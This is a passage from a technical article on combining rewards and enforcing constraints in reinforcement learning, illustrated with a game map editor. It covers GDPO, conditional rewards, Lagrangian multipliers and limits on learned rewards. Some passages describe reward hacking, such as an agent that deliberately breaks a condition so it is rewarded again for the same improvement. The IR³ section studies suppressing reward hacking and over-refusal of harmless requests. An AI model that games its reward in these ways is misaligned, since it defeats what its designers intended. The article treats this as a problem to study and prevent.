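| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.660 | 0.576 | 0.540 |

B beats A only if $a$ is below 0.5 and beats C only if $a$ is above 0.571, so no value of $a$ makes B win. On a plot of control against similarity, the straight line from A to C passes through (0.6, 0.55), and B lies just below it. If B's similarity were 0.6, B would lie above the line and win for any $a$ between 0.5 and 0.571.

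A designer who asks for the most similar map with control of at least 0.6 gets B immediately. C fails the condition, and B is more similar than A.

The agent could also make A half the time and C the other half. Its average control would be 0.6 and its average similarity 0.55, which is better than B. But every map it delivers is either A or C, so it breaks the condition half the time. The same survey notes that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, even if the averages look good. A studio that needs one working map has a similar reason to prefer B.

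### Convex and non-convex Pareto fronts

An output is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves one measure without making another worse. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front. A front is convex if it bulges outwards and non-convex if it has a dent, as this one does at B. A weighted sum can't select a point inside a dent.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may act at random, because mixtures fill in the dents in the Pareto front. Weighted sums can miss some if policies must be deterministic. Even with random policies, a weight gives poor control over the mixture. At $a = 0.538$, A, C and every mixture of them have the same total, so training could end with any of them. A slightly higher $a$ gives pure A and a slightly lower one gives pure C. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front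 in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with two objectives, mixing two deterministic policies is enough, even for a non-linear total, as long as improving either objective always improves the total.

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested how much of a non-convex Pareto front weighted sums can find in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). In one environment, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The ten Pareto-optimal solutions lie on a front that curves inwards. Agents trained with eleven weightings found only the two extreme solutions, while Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many trade-offs at once, found nine. In a second environment with three objectives, 64 weightings produced at most 14 different solutions, so many of the training runs found nothing new.

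Other formulas can select a point in a dent. Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far an output falls short of the best achievable value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. The best value here is 0.9 for both control and similarity, so B falls short by 0.3 on control and 0.4 on similarity. With equal weights of 0.5, Chebyshev scalarisation selects B, because B's largest weighted shortfall is 0.20, compared with 0.35 for A and 0.30 for C.

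In theory, this method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but in Shah and Jeewa's submarine test it found only three of the ten. In their other environment, it found fewer solutions than the weighted sum. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version handles dents in the Pareto front better than weighted sums do, but has trouble when the front also has gaps.

The Chebyshev scores of individual steps don't add up to the score of their total reward. If the ideal total is (3, 3), two steps with rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0) reach it, yet each step scores poorly on its own. A map editor could avoid this problem because control and similarity both describe the current map, so the designer could score the whole map with any formula and reward the change in that score after each edit.

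Threshold rules have a related problem. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that applied the rule "meet the threshold, then maximise the rest" to each action separately. Because the outcomes of its actions were partly random, the agent ended up with a policy that did worse on average than another available policy.

A weight can make B score highest if the reward includes the required level of control. Suppose the penalty is the amount by which control falls below 0.6, so it is 0 for A and B and 0.3 for C. Subtracting $\mu$ times this penalty from similarity gives scores of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and $0.9 - 0.3\mu$ for C. B then scores highest whenever $\mu$ is above 1.33, a threshold like the one in the monster example. Baek and colleagues' constraint reward includes the target but no tolerance, so it keeps rewarding extra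 control even if the designer would be satisfied with 0.6.

### Different results, same training signal

Even a well-chosen weight can lose its intended effect inside the training algorithm. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, receives a sum of several rewards. It considers two answers to the same question and two rewards, each 0 or 1.

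Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, totals of 0 and 2 produce the same training signals as totals of 0 and 1. GDPO normalises each reward separately, multiplies the results by their weights and then adds them:

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |

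When the other answer earns neither reward, an answer that earns both now gets a stronger signal than an answer that earns only one. GDPO also rescales the signals across the whole training batch, which doesn't affect these distinctions.

Normalising each reward separately puts them all on the same scale, so the weights only have to express priority. Multiplying every cosine by 30 would change nothing, because dividing by the spread of the cosines removes the factor. GRPO normalises the weighted total within each group, and a weight can sometimes have no effect. If every map in a group has exactly twenty monsters, only similarity varies, and dividing by the spread of the total cancels the similarity weight, so the signal is the same at $w = 1$ and $w = 30$.

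However, GDPO does not solve the problem of map B. In a group of A, B and C with equal reward weights, A and B both have a total of 1.1, so GRPO gives each of them −0.58. GDPO gives 0.05 to A, −0.09 to B and 0.04 to C, which distinguishes A from B but puts B last. Within a group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, with each reward's weight divided by that reward's spread.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which a language model had to call external software in a required format. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. They also tried a seemingly simpler fix, removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, but the model then never produced the correct format.

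### Why lowering a weight may change little

Liu and colleagues found that an easy reward can dominate a harder one across a wide range of weights. They trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

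On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, although a lower weight should lead the model to write more when that helps it find the answer. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since a model can learn to shorten its answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. In training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first.

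Even a perfect learner might respond this way. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time if it writes at length and 5% of the time if it keeps within the limit. A short answer then earns $0.05 + w$ on average and a long one earns 0.20, so the short answer earns more whenever the length weight $w$ is above 0.15. A short answer is certain to earn the length reward, while writing at length raises the chance of a correct answer by only 15 percentage points.

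Their remedy is a conditional reward, which the system pays only when another reward has passed a threshold. In this case, the model earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. A short answer to the hard question now earns $0.05\,(1 + w)$ on average, so writing less pays off only if $w$ is above 3:

| Question | Correct if long | Correct if short | Short is better with the plain reward if | Short is better with the conditional reward if |
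|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 93% | $w > 0.02$ | $w > 0.02$ |
| Hard | 20% | 5% | $w > 0.15$ | $w > 3$ |

The condition therefore relaxes the length limit mainly on hard questions, which matches the results quite well. With GDPO, the share of overlong answers rose from 0.1% to only 1.4% on MATH, an easier benchmark, but from 0.2% to 12.3% on AIME:

| Training | AIME accuracy | Overlong answers on AIME |
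|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination was more accurate on AIME than the untrained model. With GDPO, switching from the plain to the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. The switch changed accuracy by less than 2 points on each of the other four benchmarks, with a slight drop on one. The effect of the weights also became more predictable with the conditional reward, as lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

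A conditional reward can also select map B. If the system rewards similarity only when control is at least 0.6, C receives just 0.3 for its control. B scores higher than A when the similarity weight exceeds the control weight. However, an agent that fails the condition loses only the similarity reward, so conditioning does not guarantee that the agent will meet the condition.

### The cost of waiting for the condition

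The agent gets no information about style until it meets the condition. This is probably acceptable for a monster count, since the constraint reward guides the agent towards twenty at every edit. It is more of a problem for path length, which IPCGRL's agents struggled to control, so an agent would rarely receive a similarity reward that depended on reaching the target length. *GraphAllocBench* reports a related difficulty, in which agents training on several objectives can fail to reach the best values for an objective with a sparse reward.

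The robot arm that stayed beside the closed door would have had no incentive to do so if it had received the similarity reward only after opening the door. But Fu and colleagues added that reward to help an agent that had never succeeded, and withholding the reward until the door was open would have removed this help.

A strict condition can also hinder editing. To move a bat, the agent has to remove it and place another, so the count temporarily drops to nineteen. Allowing an error of one monster during training would permit this step, and the designer could start with a wider tolerance and narrow it later.

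The form of the reward matters too. Suppose the system rewards changes in cosine similarity, but only while the monster count is right. The agent could improve the style, add bats to make the count wrong, ruin the layout without penalty, remove the bats and then be rewarded for the same improvement again. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited the same loophole. A safer version sets the similarity score to zero whenever the count is wrong, and rewards changes in that score. As long as the cosine is positive, the agent then loses the whole score when it leaves the permitted range.

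Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, compared a conditional reward with a gradual penalty when training vision-language models to write image captions. They rewarded correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good language. In the conditional version, the language reward counted only if the caption was between half and twice as long as the reference. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how useful a caption is for answering questions, and CapArena compares captions in pairs:

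| Length rule for the 3B model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| None | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Linear penalty | 52.7 | 72.7 | −33.0 | 90 |
| Conditional language reward | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |

Ye and colleagues argue that a linear penalty can push the model towards the reference length too early, before it has explored other ways of writing. A condition on length leaves the model free within the permitted range. But the choice of range had a large effect. Allowing captions up to three times as long as the reference raised DCScore to 54.0 and lowered CapArena to −62.7. The designer still has to tune these limits, although a length limit is easier to interpret than a weight.

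Their results also support normalising continuous rewards separately. When they summed the three rewards before normalising, DCScore fell to 38.0 and CapArena to −71.8, both worse than the untrained model. The exact weights had a modest effect by comparison. Raising the weight on correct statements from 0 to 0.1 increased DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8, but raising the weight to 0.4 increased the score only to 52.1.

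### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight also ignores the fact that a model may learn one reward long before another. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, recalculate the weights at every training step from the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a reward divided by its mean $\mu$:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_j \text{CV}_j}$$

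SAW gives a reward less weight once nearly all outputs score the same on it, on the idea that the remaining differences are mostly noise. GDPO can amplify this noise because it divides by the small spread. In one of He and colleagues' examples, noise of ±0.05 in a reward that the model has already learned becomes ±1.41, which is almost as large as the other reward's real signal of 1.73 and reverses the ranking of two answers. With SAW, the designer can still set priorities by multiplying each reward by a weight separate from the automatic adjustment.

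The improvements were small. On the software-calling task, SAW raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. On a summarisation task scored out of 20, the totals rose from 18.20 to 18.80 and from 18.80 to 19.07. These figures are averages over repeated evaluations, so they don't account for variation between training runs. But SAW added less than 3% to the training time, while a method based on comparing gradients more than doubled it. The experiments tested only two rewards at a time.

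This method suits cosine rewards poorly because the coefficient of variation depends on where zero is. Suppose the agent's cosines average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The coefficient is 0.04 if cosines are measured from 0, 0.017 if they are measured from −1, the lowest possible cosine, and 0.6 if they are measured from 0.70. Contrastive training gives no reason to prefer any of these starting points, but the choice could determine which reward gets most of the weight.

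A more serious problem is that SAW can give hard constraints too little weight. If almost every map has 19, 20 or 21 monsters, the control reward varies little and SAW lowers its weight. With coefficients of 0.02 for control and 0.2 for similarity, control would get only 9% of the weight, even though the designer may care about the difference between 19 and 20. The weight would rise again if the counts began to drift, but only after more maps had missed the target. A larger priority weight could partly compensate, but neither weight depends directly on whether the maps have 20 monsters.

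## Enforcing the constraint instead of weighing it

A designer can also use constrained reinforcement learning, which states the requirement as a limit and adjusts the weight during training until the maps meet it. This removes much of the guesswork about the weight, but the usual version controls only the average error, so individual maps can still have the wrong number of monsters.

### A weight that adjusts itself

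A Markov decision process is the formal name for a problem with states, actions and rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit $d$ on its expected total. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost, the task is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

For the map editor, the reward can be the finished map's similarity to the references, and the cost can be $|20 - m|$. With $d = 1$, the maps may miss the target of twenty monsters by at most one on average.

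The most common method combines the two into one expression, the Lagrangian, using a Lagrange multiplier $\mu \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \mu) = J_R(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes the multiplier to lower it. For a fixed $\mu$, the agent simply maximises a weighted sum, the reward minus $\mu$ times the cost. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\mu$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so a downhill step of size $\eta$ gives

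$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

The constructed monster example shows this at work. The references have 14 monsters, the reward is $30\cos(0.1(m-14))$, and the count can vary continuously. Let $d = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, and suppose the agent finds the best map for the current multiplier before each update:

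| Updates so far | Multiplier | Best count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 17.40 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 18.56 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 18.89 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 18.97 | 1.03 |

The first update adds $0.2 \times (6 - 1) = 1$ and the second adds $0.2 \times (2.60 - 1) = 0.32$. The multiplier settles at 1.44, where the best map has 19 monsters. If the references had 17 monsters instead of 14, the same procedure would settle at about 0.60, again with 19 monsters, and the designer would not have to retune anything.

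A limit of zero is more awkward because any error raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it, so an agent that sometimes makes mistakes would push it up indefinitely. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the constraint cannot be satisfied, which makes the growth a useful warning.

### Are limits easier to set than weights?

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of fixed penalties in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They trained five simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 0.4, and tried penalty coefficients from 0.00001 to 100. No coefficient worked well for every robot. Coefficients up to 0.1 often gave higher rewards but more violation, while coefficients of 1 or more usually gave lower rewards and less violation.

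This experiment exaggerates the problem with fixed penalties, though. Part of the training system was an evolutionary algorithm that selected policies by reward alone, so it kept supplying the agent with experience from policies chosen without regard to the constraint. As a result, violations sometimes increased during training when the penalty coefficients were large. Hu and colleagues' method, which used adaptive multipliers and also accounted for the constraint during selection, still failed to meet the torque limit on two of the five robots.

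Ramirez and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed coefficients and as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the coefficients came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The multiplier reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to it. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good coefficient.

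A step size is easier to choose than a coefficient because it affects how training reaches the limit, while a coefficient changes which problem training solves. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time here and under 2% in a second task, where tuning a fixed coefficient took seven full training runs.

### Constrained GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) applies this method to GRPO, the group-based algorithm discussed earlier. Its costs are indicators, which equal 1 if an output breaks a condition and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is the share of outputs that break the condition, so a designer can limit violations to, for example, 1% of outputs. The weights of the reward and all the constraints add up to 1, so one constraint can dominate when necessary, but no weight can grow indefinitely.

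GRPO's normalisation can distort these weights. If the algorithm adds the reward and costs first and normalises the total, the effective weight of each component is

$$\tilde\mu_k = \mu_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the total. Suppose the similarity has a weight of 0.9 and a spread of 0.03, while the violation indicator has a weight of 0.1 and a spread of 0.5. The products are 0.027 and 0.05, so the constraint has almost twice the influence of similarity, although its nominal weight is a ninth as large. Changing one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, and with it the effective weights of all the other components. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each component before combining them, as GDPO does with fixed weights.

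The first test used a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limit for each type of violation was 1%. With normalisation after adding, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards 1%, so the agent used the freedom that the limits allowed, and results varied less between training runs.

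The second test used a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The constraints required the car to avoid collisions it would be responsible for, stay on the drivable area and follow the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. The overall score is zero for any scene in which the car breaks one of these rules or runs a red light:

| Training | On drivable area, real scenes | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
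|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Overall score as the reward | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalised separately | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers, normalised after adding | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Multipliers with PPO | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

PPO, an older algorithm that trains an additional network to predict returns, did slightly better on the synthetic scenes, so the advantage over fixed weights seems to come mainly from the multipliers and not from GRPO itself. Using the overall score as the reward worked poorly. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the score being zero whenever the car breaks even one rule, which removes the learning signal.

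However, the best version on real scenes still left the drivable area in about one scene in fourteen, well above the limit of one in a hundred. Stating a limit does not guarantee that training will meet it. Ramirez and colleagues note that even a limit met in training may be broken on new examples.

In a third test, on school mathematics problems, the reward favoured short answers and the constraints covered correctness and format. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly when trained with Constrained GRPO, compared with 76.8% when trained with GDPO, though the Constrained GRPO answers were about twice as long. Liu and colleagues addressed the same pressure towards short answers with a conditional reward.

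### Oscillation

The monster example converged smoothly partly because its step size was small. With $\eta = 1$, the multiplier first jumps to 5, far above the required 1.44. It then takes four updates to come down to 1, at which point the best map has only 17.4 monsters. After that, the multiplier keeps overshooting in both directions and never converges.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it stays high for a while after the agent has met the limit, and it reacts late when violations return. One remedy, PID control, also uses the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that oscillation or overshoot occurred in most of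 its simulated safety tasks and that responding to the current violation damped the oscillation.

Zhang and colleagues describe PID control as highly sensitive to its settings, and *LOCU* (2026) reports that only a narrow range of settings gave fairly stable results when several constraints interacted. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify another difficulty. If the policy is held fixed, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its maximum allowed value when the cost rises above the limit. They replace this jump with a gradual response that can begin before the average cost passes the limit.

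Sometimes no multiplier makes the right output score best. In the earlier example with three maps, a multiplier on raw control would switch between A and C and never select B. Ramirez and colleagues study a continuous example, minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Every fixed multiplier leads to one end of the range, and plain multiplier updates do not converge. With enough damping, the updates found the correct answer at every limit the researchers tested.

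### A limit on the average

Even a perfectly stable multiplier enforces the constraint only on average. If the permitted average error is one monster, nine maps can have exactly the required twenty while a tenth is off by ten. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule against using more than 3 units of energy. A hard constraint applies the rule to every run, while the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process applies it only to the average over runs.

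Indicator costs limit how often violations occur, but not how bad each one is. Very low limits on violations are also hard to enforce because few sampled episodes contain one. With 64 episodes per update, as in Girgis and colleagues' grid world, a policy that breaks a rule in 0.1% of episodes would show no violation in about 94% of updates. The multiplier would gradually decrease during these updates and jump when a violation appeared.

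*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state. This makes the constraint more local but worsens the oscillation, so the multipliers need extra stabilisation.

Gaurav and colleagues point out that in environments with random outcomes, the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero. In the map editor, however, placing a bat always succeeds, so the designer can rule out a wrong count completely.

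### Ruling out violations

There are several ways to do this, and they require different things of the task:

| Method | What it does | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Action masking | Gives forbidden actions a probability of zero | A program can tell in advance which actions break the condition, and the allowed actions still lead to good outputs |
| Repair | Changes the finished output until it meets the condition | A program can find a valid output close to the original |
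| Rejection | Generates many outputs and discards the invalid ones | Checking is cheap, and valid outputs are not too rare |
| Lexicographic ordering | Compares constraint errors first, and similarity only if those are equal | The algorithm can rank whole outputs or policies |

Masking alone does not work for the monster count, because the random starting map usually has the wrong number. But the designer could start from a map with exactly twenty bats and replace the actions that add and remove bats with one that moves a bat, so every map would have twenty. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a requirement directly like this when the problem's structure allows it. Enforcing a path length of forty is harder, because moving one wall may change the length and the agent may need to pass through invalid maps to reach a better valid one.

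Repair works well for the monster count. If a finished map has 17 bats and 150 empty cells, a program can try a bat in each empty cell, keep the version with the highest cosine, and repeat this twice to reach 20 bats. That takes 447 embeddings. The result may look worse than a map planned for 20 bats, but the designer can reduce this by calculating the training reward after the repair.

Rejection, which Wu uses for platform levels, is even simpler. If a tenth of the agent's maps have twenty monsters, the chance that none of 44 maps does is about 1%. If only one map in 10,000 has the right path length, the designer needs a better agent before rejection is practical. Choosing the valid map with the highest cosine is also a form of optimisation, so with a very large number of candidates, the chosen map could be one that the encoder scores too highly.

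With lexicographic ordering, a map with 19 monsters always ranks above one with 18, even if the second has a higher similarity score. For whole-number counts, a weighted sum with a small enough similarity weight gives the same ranking. Hu and colleagues' evolutionary algorithm uses a looser version called stochastic ranking. It normally ranks policies that meet the constraint above those that break it, but sometimes compares them by reward alone. This gives a promising policy that breaks the constraint a chance to survive, but no longer guarantees that the constraint takes priority.

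### Limiting the learned reward instead

The designer can also reverse the roles, making the exact condition the objective and limiting the similarity reward. This directly addresses over-optimisation, because the agent has no reason to keep increasing the similarity reward after it stops being a useful proxy.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested several such limits in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small language model that learned to continue everyday conversations. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. In this experiment, one reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic text measures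 as a proxy for true quality.

As each reward rose, quality first improved and then declined. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point the proxy point. The best pair of values for the two rewards together differed from the two points found separately, because the rewards were correlated. They then used these values in different ways:

- A floor kept the model as close as possible to its original version while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point.
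- A cap maximised the weighted sum of the rewards without letting either exceed its proxy point.
- An equality constraint kept the model close to its original version and held each reward at its proxy point.

The floor and the equality constraint gave the best quality, with the equality constraint slightly ahead at the end. The cap did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Moving the equality targets up or down by 10% reduced quality, so the method needs fairly accurate proxy points. Finding these points requires some access to the true goal, and the main experiments used ten training runs to do it.

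Moskovitz and colleagues also note that their method guarantees convergence only for the average over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this limitation.

A floor on similarity would be risky for the map editor. If no map with twenty monsters reached the floor, the multiplier would rise and the agent would give up monsters to gain similarity. Capping the similarity reward is safer. In the monster example, the map with twenty monsters has a cosine of 0.825. If the reward stops increasing at 0.82, no other count earns more for similarity, so $\Delta$ becomes zero and twenty is the best count at any positive weight. The difficulty is finding a cap that some valid map can reach.

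*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) limits only the harmful part of a learned reward. It reconstructs the reward that a trained language model appears to follow and splits that reward into interpretable features. Features that are unusually active in known examples of reward hacking form the hacking part, and the rest form the clean part. One of the paper's methods maximises the clean part while an adaptive multiplier keeps the average hacking part below a limit, typically 10% to 20% of its original value.

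The table compares this with simpler methods. The gap is the difference between the proxy reward and a stand-in for the true one, and the last column comes from a separate test of overcautious models:

| Method | Gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the proxy | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clean part only | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty on the hacking part | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Limit on the hacking part | 0.45 | 8.8% |
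| Training on filtered examples | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The limit worked about as well as the fixed penalty, so its main advantage is that it needs no tuned penalty. Most of the improvement came from identifying the harmful features, since removing them had already reduced the gap by two thirds. The filtering method generates several answers, keeps the best one if its hacking score is low enough, and trains on the answers it keeps, much like rejection sampling. All four methods need roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so they may miss kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

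### When the condition itself is wrong

Strict enforcement can make the output worse if the measured condition doesn't match what the designer meant. This is a serious problem for the map editor, because human ratings did not always agree with the constraint metric. Suppose a designer asks for "several bats", the system translates this as 20, and the human maps for that instruction have about 14. With a weighted sum, the human maps can still move the count back towards 14. A multiplier keeps rising until the constraint outweighs their influence, so it does the most harm when the number is furthest from the intended meaning.

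The weighted sum is not a reliable correction, however. In the monster example it produced 17, which matches neither the stated number nor the references, and a different weight would have produced another compromise. If the stated number is wrong, it is better to change it. A constraint helps identify such errors because the multiplier indicates how much similarity is lost by enforcing the condition. A multiplier of 1.44, when 0.60 is enough for similar instructions, is a reason to inspect the condition, although the encoder could also be at fault.

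The designer can often replace the single number with a range, such as the range of counts in the human maps. Gaurav and colleagues learn the constraint itself from demonstrations. Their method alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint function so that its value rises for the other policies but stays within the limit for the expert. The method requires a known reward, and the constraint it learns is another approximation that can be wrong.

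This reply works only if someone can write down or learn a better condition. If the request is a preference with no clear threshold, as "several bats" may be, a weighted sum can suit it better. But if a level needs exactly one key, the designer has little reason to let style influence the count.
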